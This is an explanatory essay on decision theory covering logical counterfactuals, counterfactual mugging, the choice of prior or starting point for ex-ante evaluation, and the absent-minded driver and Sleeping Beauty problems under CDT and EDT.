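No real computer could run this search, because the search must be able to tell when no proof exists. Soares and Fallenstein offer it as a definition of the best policy, but it fails as a definition too. Suppose there are three options, High, Medium and Low, worth 3, 2 and 1, and we use the search to find the best output for a program that always outputs Low. We can prove from the axioms that this program doesn't output Medium. The statement "if it outputs Medium, it gets 3" is therefore true in standard logic, because the "if" part is false. If the search checks Medium before High, it will return Medium.

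The error doesn't arise when the search evaluates itself. If the axioms proved that the search never returns Medium, they would also prove that Medium leads to the best outcome. The search would then have to return either Medium, which would contradict the proof, or another policy that does lead to the best outcome. This result doesn't help you evaluate anybody else's procedure.

The search can also do badly when its proofs are correct. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game in which two players each write a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers total 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote, and otherwise both get nothing. A human plays against a program that uses the search and can simulate him fully. He has heard that the program is a powerful predictor, so he writes 9, expecting it to write 1, which it does.

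The better policy for the program depends again on what you hold fixed. If the human writes 9 regardless, the program gets $1 by giving way and nothing by always writing 5. But he wrote 9 because he expected the program to give way. If he could tell that it always writes 5, his best reply would be 5, and the program would get $5.

### Later work on the problem

Demski mentions two lines of progress in his comments on MacAskill's post. *Logical induction* assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. It lets an agent be uncertain about its own output, but Demski says that what people have built from it so far is closer to EDT than to FDT. *Modal UDT*, which he describes as a toy model, uses a logic of what is provable to give a deterministic agent a well-defined set of possible worlds to choose between.

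Demski also admits that the difficulty of defining these counterfactuals would seem damning if any other theory could avoid it, but he doesn't think any can. At first he argued that CDT needs them too, because physics is ultimately mathematics. He withdrew that argument after a commenter replied that one can describe a physical system mathematically and still ask what would follow from a sudden change in its state.

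Greene and Levinstein acknowledge that CDT requires imagining small miracles, in which the agent's body moves in a way that the laws of nature didn't allow, and that its technical details are unsettled too. They argue only that a small miracle is easier to reason about than a change in a mathematical fact. Scientists have well-tested methods for working out what a physical change would affect, but nobody has comparable methods for a mathematical one.

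Logicians also study counterpossibles. On David Lewis's 1973 account of counterfactuals, every counterpossible is true, so "if this program output Medium, it would get 3" and "if this program output Medium, it would get 2" are both true. Others have looked for accounts on which some counterpossibles are false, and *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (2026) is a recent contribution to the subject. To be useful here, such an account would also have to determine which other programs' outputs change when you suppose a different output for one of them.

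## Choosing the point from which the expectation is taken

The score is calculated from a point before the first observation, which in the umbrella problem clearly means before the forecast. Other problems have several moments that could count as "before", and the best policy can depend on which one you choose.

*Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) discusses a case from the philosopher Frank Arntzenius. Two baseball teams, the Yankees and the Red Sox, will play ten games, and the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each one. A bet on the Yankees gains $1 if they win and loses $2 if they don't. A bet on the Red Sox gains $2 or loses $1. Before you place each bet, an infallible predictor tells you whether you will win it.

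Before the predictor tells you whether you will win your bet, a bet on the Yankees has an expected value of 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70, and a bet on the Red Sox has an expected value of −$0.70. If you wait for the message and then apply EDT, you will bet on the Red Sox every time. Whether you hear that you will win or lose, the Red Sox look better, because a winning bet on them pays $2 instead of $1 and a losing bet loses $1 instead of $2. After ten games, you can expect to be $7 down. Someone who applied EDT before the first message and stuck to the result could expect to be $7 up.

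### The time of a plan or a resolution

David Gauthier proposed in 1986 that agents should carry out plans that were best when evaluated earlier. In Greene's restatement, if following a plan maximised expected utility at some earlier time, and the plan includes an act now, the agent should do that act.

In Newcomb's problem, planning to one-box is best before the predictor makes the forecast, because the plan will influence the forecast. Once the forecast exists, planning to take both boxes has the best causal consequences. Gauthier doesn't specify how far in advance to evaluate the plan, so his proposal can support either choice.

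He later retreated to a more cautious rule, under which you should carry out a plan only if you end up better off than if you had never committed to it. This rule works for promises. The hitchhiker who pays her driver is better off than if she had never committed to paying, because otherwise she would have died in the desert.

Gauthier's later rule fails for threats. In the ransom example, the firm that refused to pay did better on average because criminals rarely attacked such firms. But if an attack comes anyway, refusing leaves the firm worse off than if it had never committed to refusing, so the rule lets it pay. Criminals who foresee this will treat it like any other firm that pays, and its score will be −3 instead of −1.

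Edward McClennen (1990) proposes taking the expectation from the time when the agent actually made a resolution. Suppose she learns on Thursday that on Friday a psychologist will predict the choice she makes on Monday. She sees that one-boxing is the best plan and resolves to follow it. On Monday she one-boxes, because that was the best plan when she made the resolution.

But in the usual version of Newcomb's problem, the agent first hears about the prediction when she is already facing the boxes. She has made no resolution, so McClennen's theory tells her to take both. Suppose she is warned in advance half the time, which lets her resolve to take one box, and the predictor is right 99% of the time. She then averages 0.5 × $990,000 + 0.5 × $11,000 = $500,500, while an agent who always takes one box averages $990,000. In counterfactual mugging, the agent doesn't hear about the game until the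 coin has landed, so she never gets a chance to resolve to pay.

### The agent's initial beliefs

Meacham avoids this difficulty by asking what the agent *would have* committed herself to. He was responding to a puzzle by Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them all to Eve within two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, so the whole apple is worth 1. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she will be expelled from Eden and lose 10 units of utility.

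Whatever Eve does about the other pieces, accepting one more piece gains her its value and can't turn a finite number of accepted pieces into an infinite one. So she accepts every piece and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. If she had stopped after a hundred, she would have had nearly the whole apple and stayed in Eden.

Arntzenius and his coauthors blame Eve's inability to bind herself to a plan, not the theory she follows. Meacham replies that an Eve who could bind herself would be facing a different problem, and that a theory should also give good advice in this one. He suggests a rule that needs no binding. The agent does whatever her best strategy prescribes, where the best strategy is the one with the highest *cohesive expected utility*:

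CoEU(CS) = Σ_i ic(w_i : CS) × iu(w_i)

- CS is a *comprehensive strategy*, which assigns an act to every decision problem the agent could face. A decision problem here consists of her current beliefs, her utilities and the acts available. Inside the formula, CS stands for the proposition that she follows the strategy.
- w_i is one complete way the world might be, and the sum runs over all of them.
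- ic gives her initial *credences*, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1.
- iu gives her initial utilities.
- The colon is a placeholder. On an evidential reading, ic(w_i : CS) is the probability of w_i given that she follows the strategy. On a causal reading, it is roughly the probability that w_i would come about if she followed it.

This has the same form as the score, but with a strategy for every possible problem instead of a policy for one setup. It uses the agent's own probabilities.

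She may not remember what those probabilities were, and her values may have changed since. Meacham has a second formula for this, which uses her current utilities u and her current credences cr about what her initial credences might have been:

CoEU₂(CS) = Σ_i cr(ic_i) × Σ_j ic_i(w_j : CS) × u(w_j)

You could apply it to MBlume's marble, where Omega pays you 1,000 if the marble is red, provided you would have paid 1,000 had it been blue. If you think your original probability for red was equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.3, paying is worth 0.5 × (600 − 400) + 0.5 × (300 − 700) = −100. You should therefore refuse, even if your probability for red was 0.9 last year.

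The meaning of "initial" is less clear. Meacham prefers to read it as referring to the agent's *ur-priors*, the credences she ought to have if she had no evidence. Philosophers disagree about whether everyone ought to have the same ur-priors. "Initial" could also refer to the first beliefs the agent ever had, but Meacham sees no good reason to favor those over, say, her last ones. He also mentions the initial credences of an ideal person in her situation.

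### Why defer to beliefs you no longer hold?

Several people put this complaint to Meacham. He answers that a strategy takes current beliefs as an input, so his rule doesn't ignore what the agent has learned. If the complaint is that a reasonable act must maximise expected utility according to the agent's current beliefs, it assumes the standard theory he is challenging. He thinks his rule is justified to the extent that it gives the intuitively right advice.

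His point about inputs is correct, since a good policy responds to what you learn, such as which sandwich you like. But the agent's initial beliefs still determine which strategy counts as best, so part of the worry remains. Someone who has seen the coin land tails must still pay because of the probability she once gave to heads.

Relying on intuitions is also risky for Meacham, who admits that his rules have some odd results. Suppose an alcoholic likes the atmosphere at her local bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. The strategy of going and not drinking is better than staying at home, so under his rules she should go. Scoring leads to the same bad advice if the setup assumes that she will follow any policy perfectly. You can fix this by treating a lapse as a slip that has some probability, which lowers the score of going.

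An agent's initial beliefs may also be too late a point from which to take the expectation. Meacham imagines someone whose initial credences already include what is in Newcomb's boxes. If she starts life certain that there is no million, those credences give two-boxing an expected value of $1,000 and one-boxing nothing. The score uses the setup's probabilities instead. If the predictor is right 99.9% of the time, always one-boxing scores $999,000 and always two-boxing scores $2,000.

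Meacham doesn't think the agent's poverty counts against her decision theory, because she never expected one-boxing to make her rich. If she knows the chances, her credences are faulty because they don't match those chances. This seems a fair defence of the agent. It also shows that her initial credences and the probabilities in the setup are different candidates for P(c), even before she makes any observations.

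### Greene's objection about dates

Greene thinks a good theory should recommend one-boxing in Newcomb's problem and permit Susan to smoke in the lesion case. He interprets the colon in Meacham's notation causally to get the answer he wants for Susan. But the causal effect of a one-boxing strategy depends on whether the predictor has already made the prediction.

He imagines a prediction at noon on July 1st, 2017. An agent with no evidence doesn't know the date, so she has to ask how likely it is that she is located before that moment. Call this probability *b*, and suppose the predictor is almost perfect. If she is located before the prediction, a one-boxing strategy gets her $1,000,000 and a two-boxing strategy gets her $1,000. If she is located after it, the contents of the box are fixed, and two-boxing gets her $1,000 more. The advantage of one-boxing is

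999,000*b* − 1,000(1 − *b*) = 1,000,000*b* − 1,000,

which is positive only if *b* is above 0.001.

Suppose she thinks she is equally likely to be at any point in a period of 30,000 days. If the prediction comes at the end of day 40, *b* is about 0.0013 and she should one-box. If it comes at the end of day 20, *b* is about 0.0007 and she should two-box. Lowering the large prize to $10,000 raises the threshold to 0.1, so she would one-box only if the prediction came after day 3,000.

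This seems a serious problem for the causal version of Meacham's rule. In both cases, having a theory that recommends one-boxing leads the predictor to fill the box, so the date shouldn't matter. It is also hard to say what probability an agent with no evidence should assign to being alive before July 2017. An evidential reading would avoid the question of dates, but Greene rejects it because it would imply that Susan shouldn't smoke.

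Greene suggests that FDT might solve the problem, since it makes no difference to an FDT agent whether the predictor evaluates her decision function before or after the present moment. The score avoids the problem in the same way, but only if you have already decided that the forecast changes with the output. Someone who uses a causal test to decide whether it does will still need to know the date.

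### The prior in the problem

In his comments on MacAskill's critique, Demski takes the expectation using the prior that defines the decision problem. On this view, "ex ante" refers to the probabilities in the setup, not to a moment in the agent's life, so the expectation doesn't depend on whether she received a warning, what she believed as a child or what day it is.

Two agents can therefore face different problems even if they have the same options and are certain of the same results. Suppose a stranger asks you for $100 and you know you will get nothing in return. If Omega asks you for $100 after its coin has landed tails, you also know you will get nothing in return. CDT and EDT treat these as the same choice. By Demski's standard they differ, because paying the stranger scores −$100 and paying Omega scores $4,950.

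The weakness of this proposal is that the score depends on where the writer begins the setup. If you begin the description of Omega's game after the toss, the coin is no longer a chance variable and paying scores −$100. Nesov tells us about the toss and its probabilities, so his readers can agree on where to begin, but in real situations nobody specifies the starting point. Anyone who reports a score should therefore state which facts were still open at the start.

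### Making beliefs match the chances

A starting point doesn't determine what to do about an agent whose beliefs are wrong. Greene deals with this by forming what he calls an idealised experimental resolution of the problem, in three steps:

1. Describe the agent's beliefs about the problem in as much detail as necessary, including her probabilities and her views about what causes what.
2. Imagine a situation in which those beliefs are accurate, so that her credences match the objective chances.
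3. Work out how well different acts, or different kinds of decision maker, do on average in that situation.

For example, an agent might be 99% confident in a predictor who is actually a fraud and fills the opaque box by tossing a coin. One-boxers who meet this fraud average $500,000 and two-boxers average $501,000. Greene would instead imagine a predictor as good as the agent believes, in which case one-boxers average $990,000 and two-boxers $11,000. He says that judging a theory by what happens with the fraud would be like expecting a flu treatment to cure people who only think they have the flu.

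Greene says that a high frequency of correct predictions in hypothetical repeated trials would be enough to supply the chances. He doesn't insist that every problem can be resolved this way. In Death in Damascus, an experiment on acts may have no resolution, because the more confident you become that you will go to Aleppo, the more confident you become that Death is there, so the chances you are supposed to match keep changing. An experiment on decision theories is easy to set up, though, because nearly everyone dies whatever theory they use. Greene argues that we shouldn't ignore the results for problems that can be resolved just because others can't be. Similarly, someone who has a special rule for decisions without probabilities shouldn't use it when the probabilities are available.

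His stipulation corrects an agent's beliefs, but it doesn't determine whether to use her earlier or later ones. In counterfactual mugging, she would have given heads a probability of 0.5 before the toss, but she gives it 0 when Omega asks for the money. Matching the chances to her later beliefs would give heads no weight in the average. Greene's treatment of the transparent boxes suggests using her earlier beliefs, because his experiment on decision theories begins well before the agent sees what the boxes contain.

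### A digit of pi in place of the coin

Greene also idealises agents by giving them unlimited processing power. Such an agent could work out any digit of pi before observing anything, but real people can be as unsure about a distant digit as about a coin toss.

Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009) replaces the coin toss in his earlier problem with a digit of pi. Omega tells you that it has just found the 10,000th decimal digit of pi to be 8, and asks you for $100 because 8 is even. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given you $10,000, provided you would have paid had it been even.

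| Policy | Digit odd | Digit even | Score with odd and even at 0.5 each | Score with the digit fixed as even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 | −$100 |
| Refuse when asked | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The figures are the same as for the coin. But it is mathematically impossible for the 10,000th digit to be odd, so it isn't obvious that the average should include that case.

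Bloom and Demski, in *Logical Uncertainty*, define the uncertainty involved here as uncertainty about the implications of one's beliefs, or about the results of computations. Ordinary probability theory excludes it by assuming that the agent already knows everything that follows logically from what she believes. Under that assumption, if a digit is in fact even, she must assign probability 0 to its being odd. Yet 0.5 seems sensible for someone who hasn't calculated the digit and can't look it up.

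Even with weights of 0.5, the score depends on how Omega makes its prediction. Suppose the digit is in fact odd, and Omega needs to know what you would have done if it had been even. Consider a policy of calculating the digit and paying only if it is odd:

- Omega might simply run a copy of you. The copy calculates the digit, finds that it is odd and pays, so Omega gives you $10,000. When the digit is even, you refuse and lose nothing. This policy scores $5,000, which is better than always paying.
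- Omega might find the part of your reasoning that works out whether the digit is odd, replace its result with "even", and see what the rest of you does. The altered copy refuses, so you get nothing. This policy scores $0. Nesov has this method in mind.
- Omega might tell a copy of you that the digit is even and see how it responds. If the copy can't check, this works just like the coin.

Commenters questioned Nesov's method because Omega's verdict could depend on arbitrary details of its own program. Omega can find out what you would do if someone *told* you that the digit was even by giving you that input, but the question of what you would do if it *were* even may have no definite answer. One commenter asked how Omega would handle a game that depended on 0 being odd. Nesov replied that this would take the same kind of alteration, but a much more difficult one, because so much of what you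 know depends on 0 being even.

He also offers a way to avoid impossible suppositions, which is to imagine that Omega picked the digit's position at random. The position is then an ordinary chance variable, and if about half of the digits Omega might have picked are odd, paying scores about $4,950.

### Arguments for letting the digit vary

Suppose a program that can't yet calculate the millionth digit of pi must write a successor that can, and the successor will play Omega's game. The forum post *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* points out that the program only has to decide whether the successor should pay. This amounts to accepting or refusing a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. If odd and even are equally likely, accepting has an expected value of $4,950, so the program should write a successor that pays even after it proves the digit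 is even. If a good procedure must be one that its user would not have wanted to replace at the start, it should pay too.

A commenter on that post gives an example in which the two kinds of uncertainty are hard to separate. A safe contains a record of an ordinary fact, and its combination is the solution to a mathematical problem. Until you solve the problem, you are unsure about both the solution and the fact. It would be strange if a bet on one had to follow different rules from a bet on the other.

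LessWrong describes a variant of the coin problem in which paying looks less like a sacrifice for an unreal branch. Omega asks you for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then gives you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid on the other result. An agent who always pays gets $9,900 every time, and an agent who never pays gets nothing. The variant would also work with a digit that Omega reports to you. But it doesn't settle the matter, because an agent who pays only on heads gets $10,000 when the coin lands tails, which is $100 more than always paying yields. To explain why that policy is worse than always paying, you still have to give weight to heads, where it loses $100.

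### Arguments against

The most direct objection is that the odd-digit branch was never possible. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* supports paying but calls the conclusion startling, because the digit would be as obvious to a powerful enough successor as 2 + 2 = 4. The successor would be giving up money to benefit copies of itself in worlds as impossible as one where 2 + 2 = 5.

Another objection is that the problem has no definite payoffs. One commenter asks what it would mean to have *verified* that the digit was even when it is odd, since a correct verification would have shown that it was odd. Another commenter proposes a rule based on the length of proofs. If "if the digit is even, then the agent pays" has a much shorter proof than "if the digit is even, then the agent refuses", Omega should treat you as someone who pays. This gives Omega a method, but it might penalise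 you for facts about pi. A very short proof that the digit is odd would give both statements short proofs, whatever kind of agent you are.

An agent who keeps the probability at 0.5 can still calculate digits of pi before betting on them. In a straight bet that wins $10,000 on an odd digit and loses $100 on an even one, accepting without looking scores $4,950. Calculating first and accepting only if the digit is odd scores $5,000. The calculation is worth $50 here because, unlike with Nesov's Omega, your winnings on an odd digit don't depend on what you would have done with an even one.

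*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) treats both verdicts as requirements: an agent should pay Omega but calculate the digit for a straight bet. It is hard to find probabilities that allow both. The paper proposes giving weight to two theories, ordinary arithmetic plus "the digit is even" and ordinary arithmetic plus "the digit is odd". One of them contains a contradiction, but the agent samples proofs at random, with probabilities that depend on their length, in the hope that the false theory will still give sensible answers about what each choice would earn. The agent also chooses which program to run, rather than which act to take, so it can choose a program that calculates the digit. *Open problem*, a later post about such priors, says it is still unclear how an agent could avoid updating on logical facts.

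The argument from successors seems the best reason to let a digit of pi vary, but it applies only if whoever chose the procedure didn't know the digit. A commenter notes that if Omega's game depended on whether 1 = 1, the program would have worked out the answer in advance and had no reason to write a successor that pays. So a starting point must specify what the agent had calculated by then, as well as what it had observed. A digit of pi can be a chance variable for a program that can't compute it.

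### Keeping the same prior indefinitely

Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) describes a case that tests how long to stick to a starting point. Omega asks you for $100 because its coin landed tails, and you pay. A week later it asks again and says it is using the same toss. By the original prior, heads and tails are still equally likely, so you should pay again, and again the week after.

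After a year of this you have lost $5,200. If the coin had landed heads, you would have gained $520,000, so the policy of always paying scores $257,400. The calculation is the same as for a single request, but you pay every week because of a possibility you ruled out at the beginning.

LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* says that always maximising expected utility by the prior works well in well-defined problems to which the prior assigns high probability, but that in some senses an agent who does this never learns. It describes an approach in which the agent changes some probabilities without fully updating on the evidence. A comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* gives two reasons for revising a prior: the agent may become aware of possibilities it had never considered, or may change its mind about how to set priors. Learning that a coin landed tails gives the agent neither reason,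 so an agent who revised its prior only for those reasons would keep paying Omega every week.

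## Procedures consulted more than once without memory

An agent who doesn't remember her earlier decisions can find herself in the same information state several times in one run of a problem, and her policy has to give the same output each time. Unlike someone who pays Omega every week and remembers doing so, she can't plan to refuse the second request, because she won't know that it is the second. The agreement result assumes an agent who acts exactly once, so it doesn't cover her.

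*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) introduced the standard example. A man in a bar is planning his drive home along a highway. Leaving at the first exit takes him into a disastrous area, worth 0. Leaving at the second gets him home, worth 4. If he passes both, he spends the night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another.

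Piccione and Rubinstein say a decision problem involves *absentmindedness* when a single path through it reaches the same information state more than once. This is a special case of *imperfect recall*, in which an agent forgets something she knew earlier.

### The best policy at the bar

The driver has two deterministic policies. Always leaving scores 0 and always driving on scores 1. Neither gets him home, because getting home requires driving on at one exit and leaving at the next.

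Suppose instead that he drives on with probability *p* at each exit. He gets home with probability *p*(1 − *p*) and reaches the motel with probability *p*², so his score is

4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*².

The slope of this curve, 4 − 6*p*, is zero at *p* = 2/3, where the score reaches its maximum of 4/3. Tossing a fair coin at each exit scores nearly as high, at 1.25.

The driver has to toss at each exit. If he tosses once at the bar to decide between always leaving and always driving on, his expected score is a weighted average of 0 and 1. When he tosses at each exit, his score contains *p*², so it isn't a weighted average of the scores of his two deterministic policies, and the usual argument against randomising fails. According to Piccione and Rubinstein, Isbell proved in 1957 that only absentmindedness can make randomising at the moment of action strictly better than every deterministic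 policy.

No one is predicting the driver. As Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* points out, his two decisions are correlated just because of his imperfect memory.

### The conflict on the road

Now suppose he has settled on *p* = 2/3 and reaches an exit. In every three trips he meets three first exits and, on average, two second exits, so the probability that this is a first exit seems to be 3/5. Call this probability *a*. If he picks a new *p* for this exit and any later one, he expects

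*a*(4*p* − 3*p*²) + (1 − *a*)(4 − 3*p*).

The second bracket is his expected payoff from the second exit onwards. The whole expression is highest at *p* = (7*a* − 3)/(6*a*), or at 0 if that is negative. The formula gives his original 2/3 only if he is certain that he is at the first exit. With *a* = 3/5, it gives *p* = 1/3, for an expected payoff of 1.8, compared with 1.6 if he keeps to 2/3.

But if he reasons this way at every exit, his policy is *p* = 1/3, which scores only 1, the same as never leaving the highway. The calculation goes wrong because the figure of 3/5 came from driving on two-thirds of the time. Under *p* = 1/3, three-quarters of the exits he meets are first exits, and the formula then gives *p* = 1/2. If he keeps correcting himself, he ends up at *p* = 4/9, the only policy this reasoning would not change, which scores about 1.19.

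Piccione and Rubinstein find this paradoxical because the driver knew at the bar that he would reach an exit, and his preferences haven't changed, so he seems to have no reason to revise his plan. They think the puzzle is sharpest if he can't randomise. His best policy is then always to drive on. When he reaches an exit, he gives equal probability to the two locations, so leaving looks worth 2 and driving on worth 1. But if he would leave for that reason now, he would have left at the first exit too. So he must be at the first exit, where leaving is worth 0.

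### Changing only the present choice

Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, agree that the considerations at the bar and at the exit differ, but deny that there is any inconsistency. In their view, a driver at one exit decides only what he does there. He should therefore hold his behaviour at the other exit fixed at 2/3 and ask which act is better now:

- If he leaves, he gets 0 at the first exit and 4 at the second, so he expects 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6.
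- If he drives on at the first exit, he will get home a third of the time and reach the motel otherwise, which is worth 2. Driving on at the second is worth 1. So he expects 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6.

The two acts tie, and so does any mixture of them. He has no reason to depart from his plan.

The tie occurs because the advantage of driving on is zero exactly where the score stops rising. If he holds the other choice fixed at a probability *q* of driving on and bases his beliefs on *q* as well, driving on beats leaving by (4 − 6*q*)/(1 + *q*). The numerator is the slope of the score at *q*, and the denominator is the average number of exits he meets on a trip.

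Piccione and Rubinstein were not persuaded, and in their reply to critics, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), they ask what "mysterious psychic process" would convince a driver that changing his mind now is a one-off event, when he will soon be in identical circumstances. This is a fair complaint about the psychology, but the calculation can still test his policy, because its sign always matches that of the score's slope, whatever the driver believes about his future self.

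Halpern also reaches 2/3, by assuming that the driver reconsiders only at the first exit, which makes *a* equal to 1. Piccione and Rubinstein reply that a driver who reconsiders and confirms his plan has no reason to rule out being at the second exit. Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, argues that one should never model a problem so that a path passes through the same information state twice. He replaces the driver with two agents, each equally likely to act first. Their game has a symmetric equilibrium at 2/3, but it also has one in which one agent always leaves and the other always drives on. The second equilibrium gives an average payoff of 2, which no policy of the driver's can achieve, so Gilboa's game isn't quite the driver's problem.

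Wei Dai, whose 2009 post led to UDT, asks in a forum post also titled *The Absent-Minded Driver* why the driver shouldn't just remember or recompute the policy that was best at the bar and carry it out. He can do this without assigning a probability to being at the first exit. The method also works when he can't randomise, whereas both of his possible policies then fail the test proposed by Aumann and his coauthors. If his policy is always to drive on, leaving appears to be worth 2 and driving on only 1. If his policy is always to leave, driving on appears to be worth 4 and leaving 0.

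### Averages per trip and averages per exit

One remaining oddity is that the driver values the trip at 4/3 at the bar but at 1.6 when he is at an exit. In their reply, Piccione and Rubinstein quote Grove and Halpern's observation that he would think 4/3 a fair price for the trip before setting out, yet refuse the same offer at the first exit he meets, even though he knew he would meet one.

In nine typical trips with *p* = 2/3, three end in the disastrous area, two at home and four at the motel, for a total payoff of 12, or 4/3 per trip. The driver meets one exit on each of the first three trips and two on each of the other six, for fifteen exits in all. If the trip's final payoff is recorded at every exit, the total is 24, or 1.6 per exit, which is higher than the average per trip because the six better trips are counted twice.

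Aumann, Hart and Perry's companion paper, *The Forgetful Passenger*, shows that such double counting can be appropriate for bets offered at every intersection. A car turns off at each of two intersections with probability one half. At each one, a passenger who can't tell them apart may buy a $30 ticket that pays $100 if the car stays on the road to the end. Buying one ticket at the start of the trip would lose $5 on average, because the car goes all the way only a quarter of the time. But buying at every intersection gains $5 per trip on average, because the ticket at the first intersection loses $5 on average and the one at the second gains $20 on average in the half of trips that get that far.

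However, the driver receives the payoff for reaching home or the motel only once. A commenter on Dai's post calculated that a driver who ignores this and picks *p* to maximise his average per exit, (8*p* − 6*p*²)/(1 + *p*), would drive on with probability 0.53, and his score would fall to about 1.28.

### Matching beliefs to decision theories

A *self-locating belief* is a belief about where or when one is, such as the driver's belief about which exit he has reached. The best-known dispute about such beliefs concerns Sleeping Beauty. She goes to sleep, and experimenters toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and erase her memory of the first waking before the second. "Halvers" think that when she wakes she should assign heads a probability of 1/2, and "thirders" think she should assign it 1/3.

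*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) states the general versions of both rules, which Piccione and Rubinstein had already defined under other names. Let *I* be an information state, *h* a point in the problem that belongs to *I*, and *z* a complete path through the problem.

- *Generalised thirding*: P(*h* given *I*) = P(*h*) ÷ (the sum of P(*h*′) over all points *h*′ in *I*). The sum is the expected number of visits to *I* and can exceed 1.
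- *Generalised double halving*: P(*z* given *I*) = P(*z*) ÷ P(the agent visits *I* at least once), for every path *z* that passes through *I*.

Neither rule gives good decisions by itself. Piccione and Rubinstein describe a bet that pays $1.10 on heads, when the agent wakes once, and costs her $1 at each waking on tails, when she wakes twice. A halver who considers only the present waking accepts, because she expects to gain 0.5 × $1.10 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.05. But if she accepts at every waking, she loses $2 on tails and averages 0.5 × $1.10 − 0.5 × $2 = −$0.45.

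The combination is at fault. CDT counts one $1 loss on tails, while EDT counts two because accepting now is evidence that she also accepts at the other waking. The table gives the value each combination assigns to this bet and to a better one that pays $3 on heads, along with the policy the absent-minded driver would settle on.

| Combination | $1.10 bet | $3 bet | Driver's *p* | Driver's score |
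|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT with thirding | −$0.30 | +$0.33 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| EDT with halving | −$0.45 | +$0.50 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| CDT with halving | +$0.05 | +$1.00 | 0.74 | 1.32 |
| EDT with thirding | −$0.97 | −$0.33 | 0.53 | 1.28 |

Accepting the first bet at every waking scores −$0.45, and accepting the second scores +$0.50. CDT with thirding and EDT with halving correctly accept only the second bet. CDT with halving undercounts the losses and accepts both, and EDT with thirding overcounts them and rejects both. Whether a belief makes money therefore depends on the decision theory Beauty combines it with, so asking which belief makes money can't by itself settle whether she should believe 1/2 or 1/3.

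### Two kinds of equilibrium

Each of the two good combinations defines an equilibrium, a policy the agent would see no reason to change in any information state she might reach. Under CDT with thirding, she considers changing her act on this visit and holds everything else fixed, including her acts on other visits to the same state. Under EDT with halving, she considers changing her output for the whole state and holds fixed only her outputs for other states.

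Building on earlier work, Tewolde and colleagues state that every policy with the highest possible score is an EDT equilibrium, and that every EDT equilibrium is a CDT equilibrium. Every finite problem has a best policy, so it also has both kinds of equilibrium. For the absent-minded driver, *p* = 2/3 is the only best policy and the only equilibrium of either kind.

One of their examples shows that the converses fail. In one information state the agent chooses L, C or R, and in another she chooses X or Y. L brings her back to the first state, and she doesn't know that she has been there before. The sequence L, R, X pays 5, the sequence R, Y pays 1, and every other sequence pays 0. If each letter stands for the probability of its act, the score is 5 × L × R × X + R × Y.

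| Policy | Score | EDT equilibrium? | CDT equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| L or R with equal probability, then X | 1.25 | Yes | Yes |
| R, then Y | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| C, then X | 0 | No | Yes |

An agent who plays C and X gets nothing by switching to L once, because she will play C when she returns. Switching to R once leads straight to X, which also gives her nothing. She would have to mix L and R on both visits to gain anything, and she can't consider that under CDT. She can under EDT, which therefore rules out playing C and X. But EDT still allows R followed by Y, because improving on that policy requires changing the outputs for both states together.

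An equilibrium can therefore score well below the optimum, even without absentmindedness. If no path visits a state twice, the two kinds of equilibrium are identical, but an agent who forgets her first move can still be in a suboptimal equilibrium. Piccione and Rubinstein give an example in which the best plan is to go right both times, but going left both times is also an equilibrium because changing only one of the choices doesn't help.

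The results also require each decision point to belong to exactly one information state. In *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, Board relaxes this requirement and constructs a case in which the best plan fails the test of Aumann and his coauthors.

Mathematically, the two notions correspond to two ways of searching for the top of the score's surface. An EDT equilibrium has the best possible output for each state, given the outputs for the others. A CDT equilibrium is what optimisation theorists call a Karush–Kuhn–Tucker point, where no small change in the probabilities raises the score to first order. The link is the relation that produced the driver's tie:

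slope of the score in the direction of act *a* = expected visits to the state × CDT-with-thirding value of *a*.

### From forgetful agents to predictors

If the predictor forecasts by simulating the agent, Newcomb's problem is also a case of one procedure acting twice in the same information state. An agent who sees the boxes can't tell whether she is real or simulated. Cooper and colleagues ask how close this uncertainty can bring CDT to the policy with the best score.

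With a perfect predictor, suppose she gives equal probability to being the real agent and the simulated one. If she is the simulation, one-boxing causes the predictor to add $1,000,000, and if she is real, it costs her $1,000. CDT then values one-boxing at $499,500 more than two-boxing. For the predictor who is right 75% of the time, suppose a coin toss determines what the predictor does. On heads it fills the box at random, and on tails it simulates her. Thirding gives her a 1/3 chance of being the simulation, so CDT values one-boxing at about $332,667 more. Multiplying these advantages by the average number of times she acts, which is 2 in the first case and 1.5 in the second, gives $999,000 and $499,000, the differences between the scores.

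Dorothea's twin Theodora is harder to treat this way, because her chance of cooperating is a nonlinear function of Dorothea's. Cooper and colleagues reproduce that function exactly by having Theodora run three simulations of Dorothea each time she decides, then follow the majority with probability 5/6 and do the opposite with probability 1/6. Theodora decides twice, so there are six simulations and one real Dorothea. Thirding therefore gives Dorothea a 1/7 probability of being the real one.

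Exact models of this kind exist only when the dependence is a polynomial of a suitable form. For smooth dependence in general, Cooper and colleagues define *generalised generalised thirding*, a rule that assigns self-locating beliefs directly. They prove that, under this rule, CDT can endorse every policy with the best score.

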